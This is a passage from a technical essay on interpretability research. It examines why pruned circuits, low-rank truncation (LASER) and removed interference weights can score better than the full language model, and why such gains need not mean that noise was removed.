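| O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 40 | 3.62 | 102% | 101% |
| Random heads from outside their circuit | 40 | −2.23 | −63% | 19% |

Both circuits beat the complete model, but the size of the gain depends on the formula. The result for random heads depends on it even more.

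O'Neill and Bui also tested a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. They describe their circuit as surpassing GPT-2 on this task too, but the results are mixed. The probability of valid years minus that of invalid years was 76.54 percent for the circuit and 76.96 percent for GPT-2. The circuit did better only on the sharpness of the cutoff between valid and invalid years, scoring 5.76 percent against GPT-2's 5.57 percent.

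*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reports a much higher score. Hanna and Mueller studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers to expect the wrong structure. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can continue with a full stop or "was". Hanna and Mueller built their circuits from features, readable components that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model's activations.

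In Pythia-70m, a small open language model, the circuit for sentences like the first had 65 features and a faithfulness score of 3.48. The circuit for sentences like the second had 155 features and a score of 0.20. In the larger Gemma-2-2b, the scores were 0.23 and 0.07. Hanna and Mueller treat scores both above and below 1 (100 percent) as signs that important features are missing. They suspect that the 3.48 circuit lacks many of the features that favour the comma. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1 and came close only after many hundreds of features were included.

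The score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference, measured from the ablated baseline, was on average 3.48 times the model's. It does not mean that the circuit is more accurate, because neither continuation of an ambiguous fragment is wrong. Hanna and Mueller's averaging method may also have raised the score. They average the ratios for individual sentences, so sentences on which the model barely moves from the baseline can dominate the result. Suppose the model moves by 4 on one sentence and 0.2 on another, while the circuit moves by 3.2 and 1.2. The ratios are 0.8 and 6, which average 3.4, although the circuit's total movement is only about 5 percent larger than the model's.

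The incomplete circuits still contained features that affect the model's behavior. When Hanna and Mueller changed the values of the features they had interpreted, Pythia-70m's preferences reversed, while changing random features did not reverse them. This also held on almost 16,000 further sentences.

### Heads that lower the right answer

A circuit can score above 100 percent because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. In the indirect-object task, for example, attention heads called name movers raise the logit of the right answer, "Mary", while others called negative name movers lower it.

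Suppose four heads raise the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and a fifth lowers it by 1.5. With everything ablated, the difference is 0. The complete model then reaches 3.5 and a circuit without the fifth head reaches 5.0, so the circuit's faithfulness score is 5.0/3.5 ≈ 1.43, or 143 percent. The model assigns "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John", while the circuit assigns it about 148 times the probability. Above 100 percent, a higher score means that the circuit's logit difference is further from the model's.

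The omitted heads have a useful function, which researchers call *copy suppression*. If earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. O'Neill and Bui describe the negative name movers as calibrating the probability of the name. This matters because a model that copies names too confidently incurs a high loss when the next word is something else.

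Removing such a head can help on the test and hurt elsewhere. For example, suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, and "Mary" is right 97 percent of the time in ordinary text but always right on the test prompts.

| Version | Loss on test prompts | Expected loss in ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete model, logit difference 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.135 |
| Circuit without the opposing head, 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.157 |

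The head looks like an error because the test contains only cases where caution is unnecessary. But it is still part of how the model arrives at its answer on those prompts, so an account without it predicts the wrong probabilities. The denoising interpretation fails here because the head performs a learned, systematic computation that is useful outside the test.

This mechanism may not explain every score above 100 percent. According to O'Neill and Bui, the hand-found circuit includes the negative name movers, yet it reaches 116 percent without a baseline. Other heads that lower the right answer's score may lie outside the circuit. The corrupted outputs of deleted heads may also change what the remaining heads do, so that their effects no longer add up as they do in the example.

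The method used to choose a circuit's components affects how many opposing ones it keeps. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect, so the circuit can include both harmful and helpful edges. They point out that ranking by the signed effect would give better-performing circuits but would discard components that matter because they lower performance. On a task that asks for the category a word belongs to, such as gems for diamonds, one version of their method found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits built from directly measured effects didn't perform as well. They caution that the better circuit may perform well because it leaves out heads with large negative effects.

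### Ablation artefacts, averages and optimised masks

Ablation can also improve performance by accident. Chan and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts numbers and contains a module that is irrelevant to the data under study. Fixing the module at its average activation may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use and that happens to produce larger outputs. The ablation would then lower the error on data where the predictions were too low and raise it on data where they were too high. Neither change shows what the module normally does.

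Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that this kind of accident should hurt much more often than it helps. That is plausible when researchers ablate a component without regard to the result. It is less reassuring when an algorithm tries many combinations and keeps the best performers, because it will keep the rare accidents that help.

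Such searches usually use *mask optimisation*. Each component gets an on/off switch, and training adjusts the switches to lower the task loss while keeping as few components as possible. The model's weights stay fixed, but choosing the switches is itself a powerful form of learning. A network with 1,000 components has about 10³⁰¹ possible subnetworks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) cites earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing about the tasks, so the solutions must have come from selecting which random parts to keep.

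A reader of Drori's post compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that learn well. In lottery ticket research, however, the subnetwork's weights are trained after it is found, while in the work Drori cites, applying the mask was enough for the subnetwork to perform well.

Even when the score is exactly 100 percent, averaging can conceal large differences between the two models' outputs. Suppose a network outputs sin x, a proposed substitute outputs cos x, and the true value is sin x + cos x. Over complete cycles, both have an average squared error of 0.5, and the loss after shuffling is 1.5, so the substitute recovers exactly 100 percent of the loss. Yet the average squared difference between their outputs is 1, twice either model's error.

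Comparing outputs on each input would reveal the cosine but not every missing component, because components can cancel. Suppose a network adds sin x twice and subtracts it once. A circuit with only one of the two components that add sin x gives the same output as the network on every input, but it omits two thirds of the computation.

### Keeping the cost of interference

Chan and colleagues accept that the percent of loss recovered can exceed 100 or fall below 0. They regard it as an aid for comparing losses, and say that explanations that score closer to 100 percent give predictions more consistent with the model's. By that standard, a score of 120 percent is as far off as 80 percent.

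They also have a way to stop a substitute from gaining merely because it drops noise. It applies to a neuron that handles two variables at once, which interfere with each other. They split the neuron's output into the useful terms and an interference term, then replace the interference term with its value on other, randomly chosen inputs. This breaks any connection between the interference and the current input but preserves the average harm the interference does.

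In a simple version, a neuron should compute x₁² + x₂² but computes (x₁ + x₂)², so its output contains an unwanted 2x₁x₂. The variables are independent, and each is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability. The loss after shuffling is 40.

| Treatment of the interference | Average squared error | Loss recovered | Average squared difference from the neuron's output |
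| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| Fixed at its average, which is 0 | 0 | 111% | 4 |
| Replaced with its value on other inputs | 4 | 100% | 8 |

Replacing the interference with its average removes its variation, so the explanation appears to outperform the neuron. Resampling the interference brings the loss back to the neuron's level, but it doubles the squared difference from the neuron's real outputs because the errors now fall on the wrong inputs. The resampled version therefore explains the neuron's average performance but predicts its individual outputs less well than the averaged version does.

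Chan and colleagues deliberately chose to explain average loss. Matching every output would require explaining the noise too, and even a randomly initialised network would need a full account of its arbitrary answers. That is a good reason if the aim is to explain why a model succeeds, but predicting its failures requires knowing which inputs the interference affects. Chan and colleagues add that resampling works only if the interference has no structure. If another part of the network compensates for the errors, the explanation has to include that part.

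### Two benchmark scores for two aims

*MIB* gives names and formulas to its two ways of grading circuits. If f(k) is the faithfulness score of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from k = 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards high performance at every size. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any distance from the model's performance, so a circuit with a score of 1.43 is as bad as one with 0.57. In practice, the benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and estimates the areas from those. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used both scores, recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm.

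CMD removes the reward for overshooting, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that it can still favour a method that leaves out opposing components. A method that correctly identifies a strongly negative component adds it to the circuit early, which lowers performance and so increases the distance from the model. In the five-head example above, a method that ranks heads by the absolute size of their effect adds the opposing head second, while one that ranks them by signed effect adds it last.

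| Heads in the circuit | Score when ranked by absolute size | Score when ranked by signed effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average score (as in CPR) | 0.59 | 1.02 |
| Average distance from 1 (as in CMD) | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The second method is better by both measures, although it ranks the second most important head last. CMD is still useful because it would correctly reject the four-head circuit at 1.43. But a good average over many sizes is weak evidence that a method has found the heads that oppose the answer.

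MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. With this model, the benchmark can test directly whether a method selects the right edges, so a wrong circuit does not score higher for performing well.

### Controls for the search itself

Scoring each prompt separately, for instance with the KL divergence that Geng and colleagues used, prevents errors on different prompts from cancelling out. But the search for the circuit may still have produced its performance.

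The random heads in O'Neill and Bui's comparison are one control, like the random weights that Dawes and Corrigan used for judges' formulas. The random heads did far worse than the chosen circuit, so keeping any 40 heads was not enough for a good score. O'Neill and Bui also selected heads whose activity differed between normal and corrupted prompts, rather than heads that performed well on the task, and they set the cutoff for inclusion by agreement with the hand-found circuit.

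Random circuits are too weak a control for an optimised mask, because the mask is the best of an enormous number of candidates. A fairer comparison would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, or on a task the model never learned. If the search also succeeds there, its success on the real task is only weak evidence about the model.

In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who splits networks' weights into simpler parts proposed changing the ablation instead, because deleting everything outside a circuit lets the search exploit cancellations between the deleted parts. In the proposed test, a second optimisation procedure, called an adversary, searches for the combination of deletions outside the circuit that makes the loss as high as possible. A circuit passes only if it performs well under the worst combination.

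In the five-head example, the adversary would leave the opposing head in place, and the four-head circuit would fall from 5.0 to 3.5, losing its advantage over the model. Without limits, though, the adversary can damage a faithful circuit by fitting random noise to each input, so the researcher's group makes it use the same deletions for a whole batch of inputs.

### Readable circuits in weight-sparse transformers

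Weight-sparse transformers are a promising place to look for faithful circuits because their designers made them easy to interpret. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and a researcher can hope to follow them all.

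They then used mask optimisation to find circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The search minimised a combination of task loss and circuit size, and replaced deleted activations with their averages. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had only 12 nodes and 9 edges.

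The search is for a circuit with a low task loss, usually 0.15 nats, and does not involve comparing the circuit's outputs with the complete model's. Because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, Gao and colleagues also fitted a new scale and offset for the models' final logits. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. This correction can raise a circuit's score without making the circuit a better description of the model.

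Drori repeated the main experiment on small two-layer models trained on simple stories and reproduced most of the original result. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits that looked readable. Drori then tested whether the circuits described the models.

One task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she" to match the name. Drori replaced it with a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense task was only somewhat harder. A model trained on stories would hardly ever continue a sentence that way. The circuit far outperforms the model on this task because pruning created a behaviour that the model did not have.

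The circuits for sensible tasks also changed the computation. In one circuit for choosing "he" or "she", pruning removed the part of an attention head that sets which words it attends to. The head attends strongly to the name in the complete model, but in the circuit it attends equally to every word and gets the name only because the remaining nodes respond almost only to names. Elsewhere, a node that detected questions in the pruned model did not distinguish them from other sentences in the complete one.

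These differences affected predictions on new prompts. In another of Drori's tasks, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every prompt used for pruning contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. The complete model was right on 81 percent of same-gender prompts and 89 percent of prompts like those used for pruning.

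Part of the problem may be a step that rescales activations before the model produces its answer. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies whatever remains. A few nodes that originally contributed little can then determine the answer. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Predictions for same-gender prompts improved in the larger of two models but got worse in the smaller one, so rescaling does not fully explain the problem.

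Drori also departed from the original ablation by setting deleted activations to zero, because that usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that replacing them with averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method and does not show that training with sparse weights is a mistake. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up paper presented in 2026, tries to avoid the problem of narrow tasks by testing whether researchers can understand individual weights across all the training data.

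Gao and colleagues also tested their circuits by deleting each one and leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance on the task. The model therefore needs those nodes, but a necessary node can still do a different job after pruning, as Drori found. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. Even a test that replaced supposedly irrelevant activations with values from random inputs was much harder to pass than one that replaced them with averages.

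Their best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and uses the average to determine whether one list is inside another. If the complete model works this way, a long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a simple list with too many. Gao and colleagues tried both on the complete model, and it made the predicted mistakes. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, so this is not evidence for the others. For the bracket circuit, though, correctly predicting the model's mistakes is much better evidence than a low task loss.

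## Language models that answer better after their weight matrices are simplified

Pruning a model down to a circuit disables nearly everything outside that circuit. Simplifying a single weight matrix is milder because it leaves every component in place, and it too can raise a model's score. The researchers who discovered this effect thought they had removed noise, but later work suggests that the model had learned at least part of what they removed for a good reason.

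### Low-rank truncation

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. *Singular value decomposition* writes any matrix W as a sum of simple components,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….

Each component measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and adds that much of a fixed output pattern, u. The singular value σ is the component's strength. *Low-rank truncation* keeps the strongest components and drops the rest. No other matrix with as few components is closer to the original.

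For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a component with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), whose singular value is 4, and a component with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose singular value is 2. For the input (1, 0), the full matrix gives (3, 1), while truncating it to the stronger component gives (2, 2). If these numbers are scores for two possible answers, the first answer scores higher with the full matrix, but the two tie after truncation because only the weaker component distinguished them.

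### LASER

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER, in *The Truth is in There*. LASER replaces one weight matrix in a trained language model with a lower-rank approximation, without further training. For each model and task, they tried different matrices, layers and amounts of reduction, chose the version that was most accurate on a fifth of the data, and tested it on the rest.

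The model studied most closely was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It was tested on CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as what Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is. Truncating the attention matrices helped little. Truncating the matrices in the MLPs (the blocks of neurons) hurt performance in early layers but began to help at around layer 20. The best single truncation raised accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 percent.

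The table gives accuracy in percent before and after truncation for six of the eight tasks.

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (questions with long answers) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender from a short biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
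| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| Questions from Wikidata | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |

Across eight tasks, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 22 the task loss got worse. On the gender task, GPT-J's accuracy rose by almost 27 points while its loss increased from 3.86 to 4.20.

The search is too small to explain gains of this size. For GPT-J it covered 504 candidates (28 layers, two matrices in each and nine amounts of truncation), far fewer than mask optimisation can choose from. Sharma and colleagues also tested the best candidate on new questions.

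### What the dropped components output alone

To find out what they had removed, Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the weak components of the truncated matrix, using questions that the model got right only after truncation. The complete model had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". With only the weak components, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, which for Darrieux would be the wrong language.

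Sharma and colleagues suggested that the matrix stores several answers that conflict and produce a generic word. On this account, dropping the weak components resolves the conflict, so truncation "acts as a denoising technique". It helped most with facts that seldom appear in GPT-J's training data, which makes sense if other signals easily drown out a weakly learned answer. Once the model answered a question correctly at some level of truncation, it also did so at stronger levels.

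They did not explain why weak components would accumulate noisy answers during training. Their observations also fit another explanation, because answering "the" is a different kind of mistake from answering with the wrong language, since "the" is often the right next word in ordinary text.

### A word association that competes with the answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) developed this explanation in *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* and expanded it in a later version, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. In one of their examples, the open model Pythia-1B is given the prompt "Madrid is located in" and assigns a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After they truncated one MLP matrix in the model's last layer, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300.

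The complete model continues the sentence with "the north of Spain", so it also names the country, just a few words later. It answers "Spain" immediately if the prompt ends with "in the country of". Truncation mainly weakened a general association between "in" and "the", which had been competing with the answer.

To study this competition, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of characters. One character served as a trigger. For each sequence, they chose a random target character, which followed the trigger half the time. A noise symbol followed it the other half. The noise symbol was the same in every sequence, but the target changed, so the network had to find it in the earlier text. Every sequence ended with the trigger, and the network predicted what came next.

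The trained network gave the noise symbol a probability of about 0.5, which is correct for its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP layer, the network gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The losses below are in nats and follow from these probabilities.

| Version | Loss if the target is always right | Loss on data like the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete network | 0.69 | 0.69 |
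| Second MLP layer removed | about 0.02 | at least 1.97 |

The removal looks like nearly perfect denoising on a test that counts only the target as correct. But it almost triples the loss on data like the network's training data, because the noise symbol is correct half the time there and the damaged network gives it a probability of at most 0.02.

The two answers come from different parts of the network. The second attention layer attends to earlier places where the target follows the trigger and not to those where the noise symbol does. The second MLP layer supplies the noise symbol. Chen and colleagues explain this division with a theorem about a simplified one-layer model. The association between trigger and noise is the same in every sequence, so the MLP layer gets a strong training signal from the first step. The corresponding signal in the attention layer is weaker by a factor of roughly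 the vocabulary size. The MLP layer therefore learns the association first, and attention can specialise in finding the target.

LASER drops some of a matrix's components, not a whole layer. To show how this could have the same effect, Chen and colleagues analysed an *associative memory*, a single matrix that stores links between inputs and outputs. Each of its two inputs should produce its own matching output most of the time and a shared noise output otherwise. They proved that, for noise rates between 0.2 and 0.4, the fully trained matrix gives the noise output as often as it occurs in the data, while the matrix's stronger component alone gives the matching output with a probability that approaches 1 as training continues.

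A matrix with a noise rate of 0.3 might produce these logits for input 1:

| Component | Output 1 | Output 2 | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | 3.85 | −3.85 | 0 |
| Weaker | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both together | 2.85 | −4.85 | 2 |

With both components, the probability of output 1 is 0.70 and that of the noise output is 0.30. With the stronger component alone, the probability of output 1 rises to 0.98. For input 2, the stronger component's first two numbers swap places, while the weaker component's numbers stay the same. So the stronger component identifies the input, and the weaker one adds the same push towards the noise output whatever the input is. Without that push, the matrix would not match its training data.

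Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern while following Pythia-1B through training. The model began to predict "the" strongly after about 10 training steps, but couldn't complete the sentences about Mary and John with the right name until about step 2,000. At step 14,000, truncation raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 in 100 such sentences.

The benefit is less consistent on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, truncation raised the accuracy of the model Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, accuracy fell from 82.7 to 82.3 percent. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. If truncation removed only noise, it should not lower accuracy when the prompt contains more examples.

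Chen and colleagues' account explains the common words that Sharma and colleagues found in the weak components better than it explains the wrong answers of the same type as the correct one. Some of those wrong answers may be errors that serve no purpose. But an answer like "the" counts as noise only on a test where the correct answer is something like "Spain", so a better score on that test can't show that the removed part was noise for the model in general.

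### Loss on the full training distribution

A better test is to measure the loss on the full range of text the model was trained to predict. If the removed part was only noise, the loss should fall or stay the same. Sharma and colleagues made this measurement for GPT-J. When they truncated an MLP input matrix, the model's *perplexity* (the exponential of its average loss per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word) rose from 4.8 to 5.0 on its own training data, an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats per token. They suggest that recalibrating the model's confidence might reverse this small increase. But the measured change is in the opposite direction from that in the modular addition network, whose loss over all possible inputs fell after the deletions.

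Work on compressing models also finds that truncation usually makes them worse. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) compares eight ways of truncating a language model's matrices. With mild truncation, even the best method raised perplexity on three text collections, from 5.68 to 5.77, 7.34 to 7.62, and 8.35 to 8.54. A model can get worse in this way and still improve on a particular benchmark. In *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025), a truncated Llama 2 improved from 31.4 to 33.4 percent on one question-answering test but fell from 26.0 to 22.1 percent on another.

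Even a lower average loss would not show that the removed part was useless. Suppose a component raises the loss by 0.02 nats on 90 percent of tokens and lowers it by 0.10 nats on the other 10 percent. Removing it improves the average by 0.008 nats, even though it helps on a tenth of the text. Researchers therefore also need to check where the removed part helps. The same check applies to interference weights, the connections that exist only because features share space.

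### Where the removed part helps

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on the open model OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They ranked components by curvature, which is how sharply the loss responds to a change in the component, averaged over a large amount of text. They then removed low-curvature components from the MLP matrices of three layers and compared the edited model's performance with the original's.

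| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit improved some logic tasks, but the other results in the table show that the model also used the removed components for facts and arithmetic. In one problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84. A researcher who tested only the logic tasks that improved might mistake the removed components for noise.

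Accuracy barely fell on common types of fact, but it fell by as much as 78 percent on rarer ones, such as who runs a company. In GPT-J, by contrast, truncation had improved accuracy most on rare facts. The models and the ways of ranking components differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they rule out any general claim that minor components contain noise that obscures rare facts.

Merullo and colleagues also report a case in which the denoising interpretation is well supported, because they added the noise themselves and so knew what it was. They trained an image classifier after giving a tenth of its training images random labels. After the same kind of edit, the classifier gave the memorised label to 3.5 percent of those images, down from 81.6 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The edited classifier is still a poor predictor of the original's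 behaviour on the mislabelled images, most of which the original gets wrong.

A small singular value is not a reliable sign of noise either, so it cannot by itself justify discarding a component. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's internal state into logits, in ten open language models. Changes along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes of equal length, yet on average they altered the predictions several times as much. These directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Dropping them raised the loss more than dropping random directions. Xu did not test the MLP matrices that LASER truncates.

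### Truncation as adaptation

More recent work uses truncation to adapt a model to a task. In *Compress to Impress* (2025), Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, including Sharma, chose truncations for each dataset using only 100 examples. They argue that so few are enough because the model mainly has to adjust to the format of the questions and answers, which repeats throughout a dataset. They still describe truncation as removing noise, but define noise as variation that is irrelevant or harmful to the task.

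The choice of truncation can depend heavily on the examples used to judge the candidates. On the epistemic reasoning task, GPT-J scored 37.1 percent unmodified and 38.3 percent with the truncation that LASER originally selected. When Sreeram and colleagues ran the same search but judged the candidates on 100 randomly chosen examples, the selected truncation scored 62.6 percent.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (2026) reports that setting fewer than 0.05 percent of a model's weights to zero can match fine-tuning all of them. The method learns which weights to delete, so it searches far more possibilities than LASER does. As with Drori's nonsense pronoun task, the improved behaviour comes partly from the choice of what to delete, so better performance on the new task is not enough reason to call the deleted weights noise.

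### Simplified models on new kinds of data

The simplified models discussed so far visibly differ from the original on the test. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a simplified model can also match the original on familiar data but differ from it on new data.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least 10 positions after the opening one. The second attention layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. The researchers simplified these lists with singular value decomposition and did not change the weight matrices.

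With only four dimensions left, the simplified models gave the same answer as the originals almost 100 percent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the originals were still almost always right, but the simplified models often disagreed with them. The strongest dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These features were enough for familiar patterns, but the originals relied on finer distinctions for new ones.

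Networks trained to complete Java code gave a similar result when tested on other programming languages. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to copy names from earlier in the code preserved 75 percent of the original's correct predictions of repeated names in Java, but as few as 61 percent in other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because other clues in real code help predict the brackets.

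In another simplification of the bracket networks, Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. The simplified networks agreed closely with the originals on both familiar and new patterns, but less closely when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the originals were right about 75 percent of the time, and the simplified networks did slightly better.

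Part of this gain came from cases where the original attended most to the correct bracket but also attended to others. Removing that extra attention may well count as denoising, since the simplified network still attends to the bracket the original attended to most. But the extra attention is why the original fails in those cases, so anyone using the simplified network to predict the original's mistakes on deep nesting would predict too few.

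## Connections a language model carries but would do better without

Sharma and colleagues could not explain why training would leave noise in a language model's weights. One possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being in French) than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Connections between overlapping features then overlap too, and some exist only because of this overlap. If these connections are noise, deleting them should improve the network. Unlike truncation, this deletion would start from a theory of where the noise comes from.

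### How shared space creates unwanted connections

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. Combining the two steps gives

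x′ = ReLU(Ux + b), where U = WᵀW.

Each entry of U is a *virtual weight*, the direct effect of one feature on another after multiplying out the steps in between. To copy every feature perfectly, U would need a 1 for each feature's connection to itself and a 0 everywhere else. That is impossible when there are more features than dimensions, because the features' directions cannot all be at right angles.

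Suppose a network fits five features into two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Each feature connects to itself with a weight of 1, to its two neighbours with cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and to the other two with cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When one feature is active, its neighbours receive a false signal of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes this signal but also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69. If both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, the false signals add up to 0.62, and the bias cancels only half of that. The arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together.

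The same thing happens to the weights between two layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes ideal weights that connect the features of one layer to those of the next. When both layers represent their features in fewer dimensions than there are features, the ideal weights have to share space too. This is called *weight superposition*, and the unwanted connections it creates are called interference weights.

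### Two definitions of an interference weight

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treated Elhage and colleagues' network as the simplest possible circuit, in which each output feature should copy the matching input feature and ignore the rest. They compressed 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time, into 20 dimensions and proposed two ways to separate real weights from interference.

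One definition compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, roughly the value it would reach if someone trained U directly instead of through the bottleneck. Interference is the difference between the two. The other definition uses the loss L:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = L(network without Uᵢⱼ) − L(complete network).

If ablating the weight raises the loss, the weight is real. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

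The ideal-weight and loss definitions can disagree. Suppose that compression shrinks a feature's connection to itself from an ideal 1 to 0.8. The connection contains −0.2 of interference by the ideal-weight definition, but all of it is real by the loss definition. The weights of −0.81 in the five-feature example are entirely interference by the ideal-weight definition, since their ideal value is 0. Their effect on the loss depends on the data, as two cases show if we ignore the bias. When both features it connects are active, such a weight lowers the receiving feature's output from 1 to 0.19. When the receiving feature is absent but the sending feature and one of the receiving feature's neighbours are active, the weight cancels the neighbour's false signal of 0.31.

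According to Olah and colleagues, interference weights raise the loss or at least do not lower it, and they would disappear if someone continued training the enlarged model, which has a separate number for every entry of U. They add that this is a simplification. The features that researchers extract are often impure, so training may slightly favour some interference weights, and a small penalty would be needed to remove them. Training several matrices at once may also change the features themselves. The enlarged model may learn connections that the original never represented, or restore weights that compression had shrunk.

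In the example with 100 features, W contains 2,000 numbers and U contains 10,000, so the retrained model could hold computation that the original could not. A better score after retraining may therefore reflect added computation as well as the removal of noise. Instead of retraining, Olah and colleagues suggest learning which virtual weights to switch off, with a small penalty on those that remain.

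Switching weights off has a milder version of the same problem. Any U that passes through 20 dimensions has a rank of at most 20. The ideal U, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has a rank of 100, so no choice of W can produce it. This network therefore cannot reach its cleaned-up version however long it trains, unlike the modular addition network, which moved towards its own as training continued.

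### A cleaned-up toy network with a lower loss

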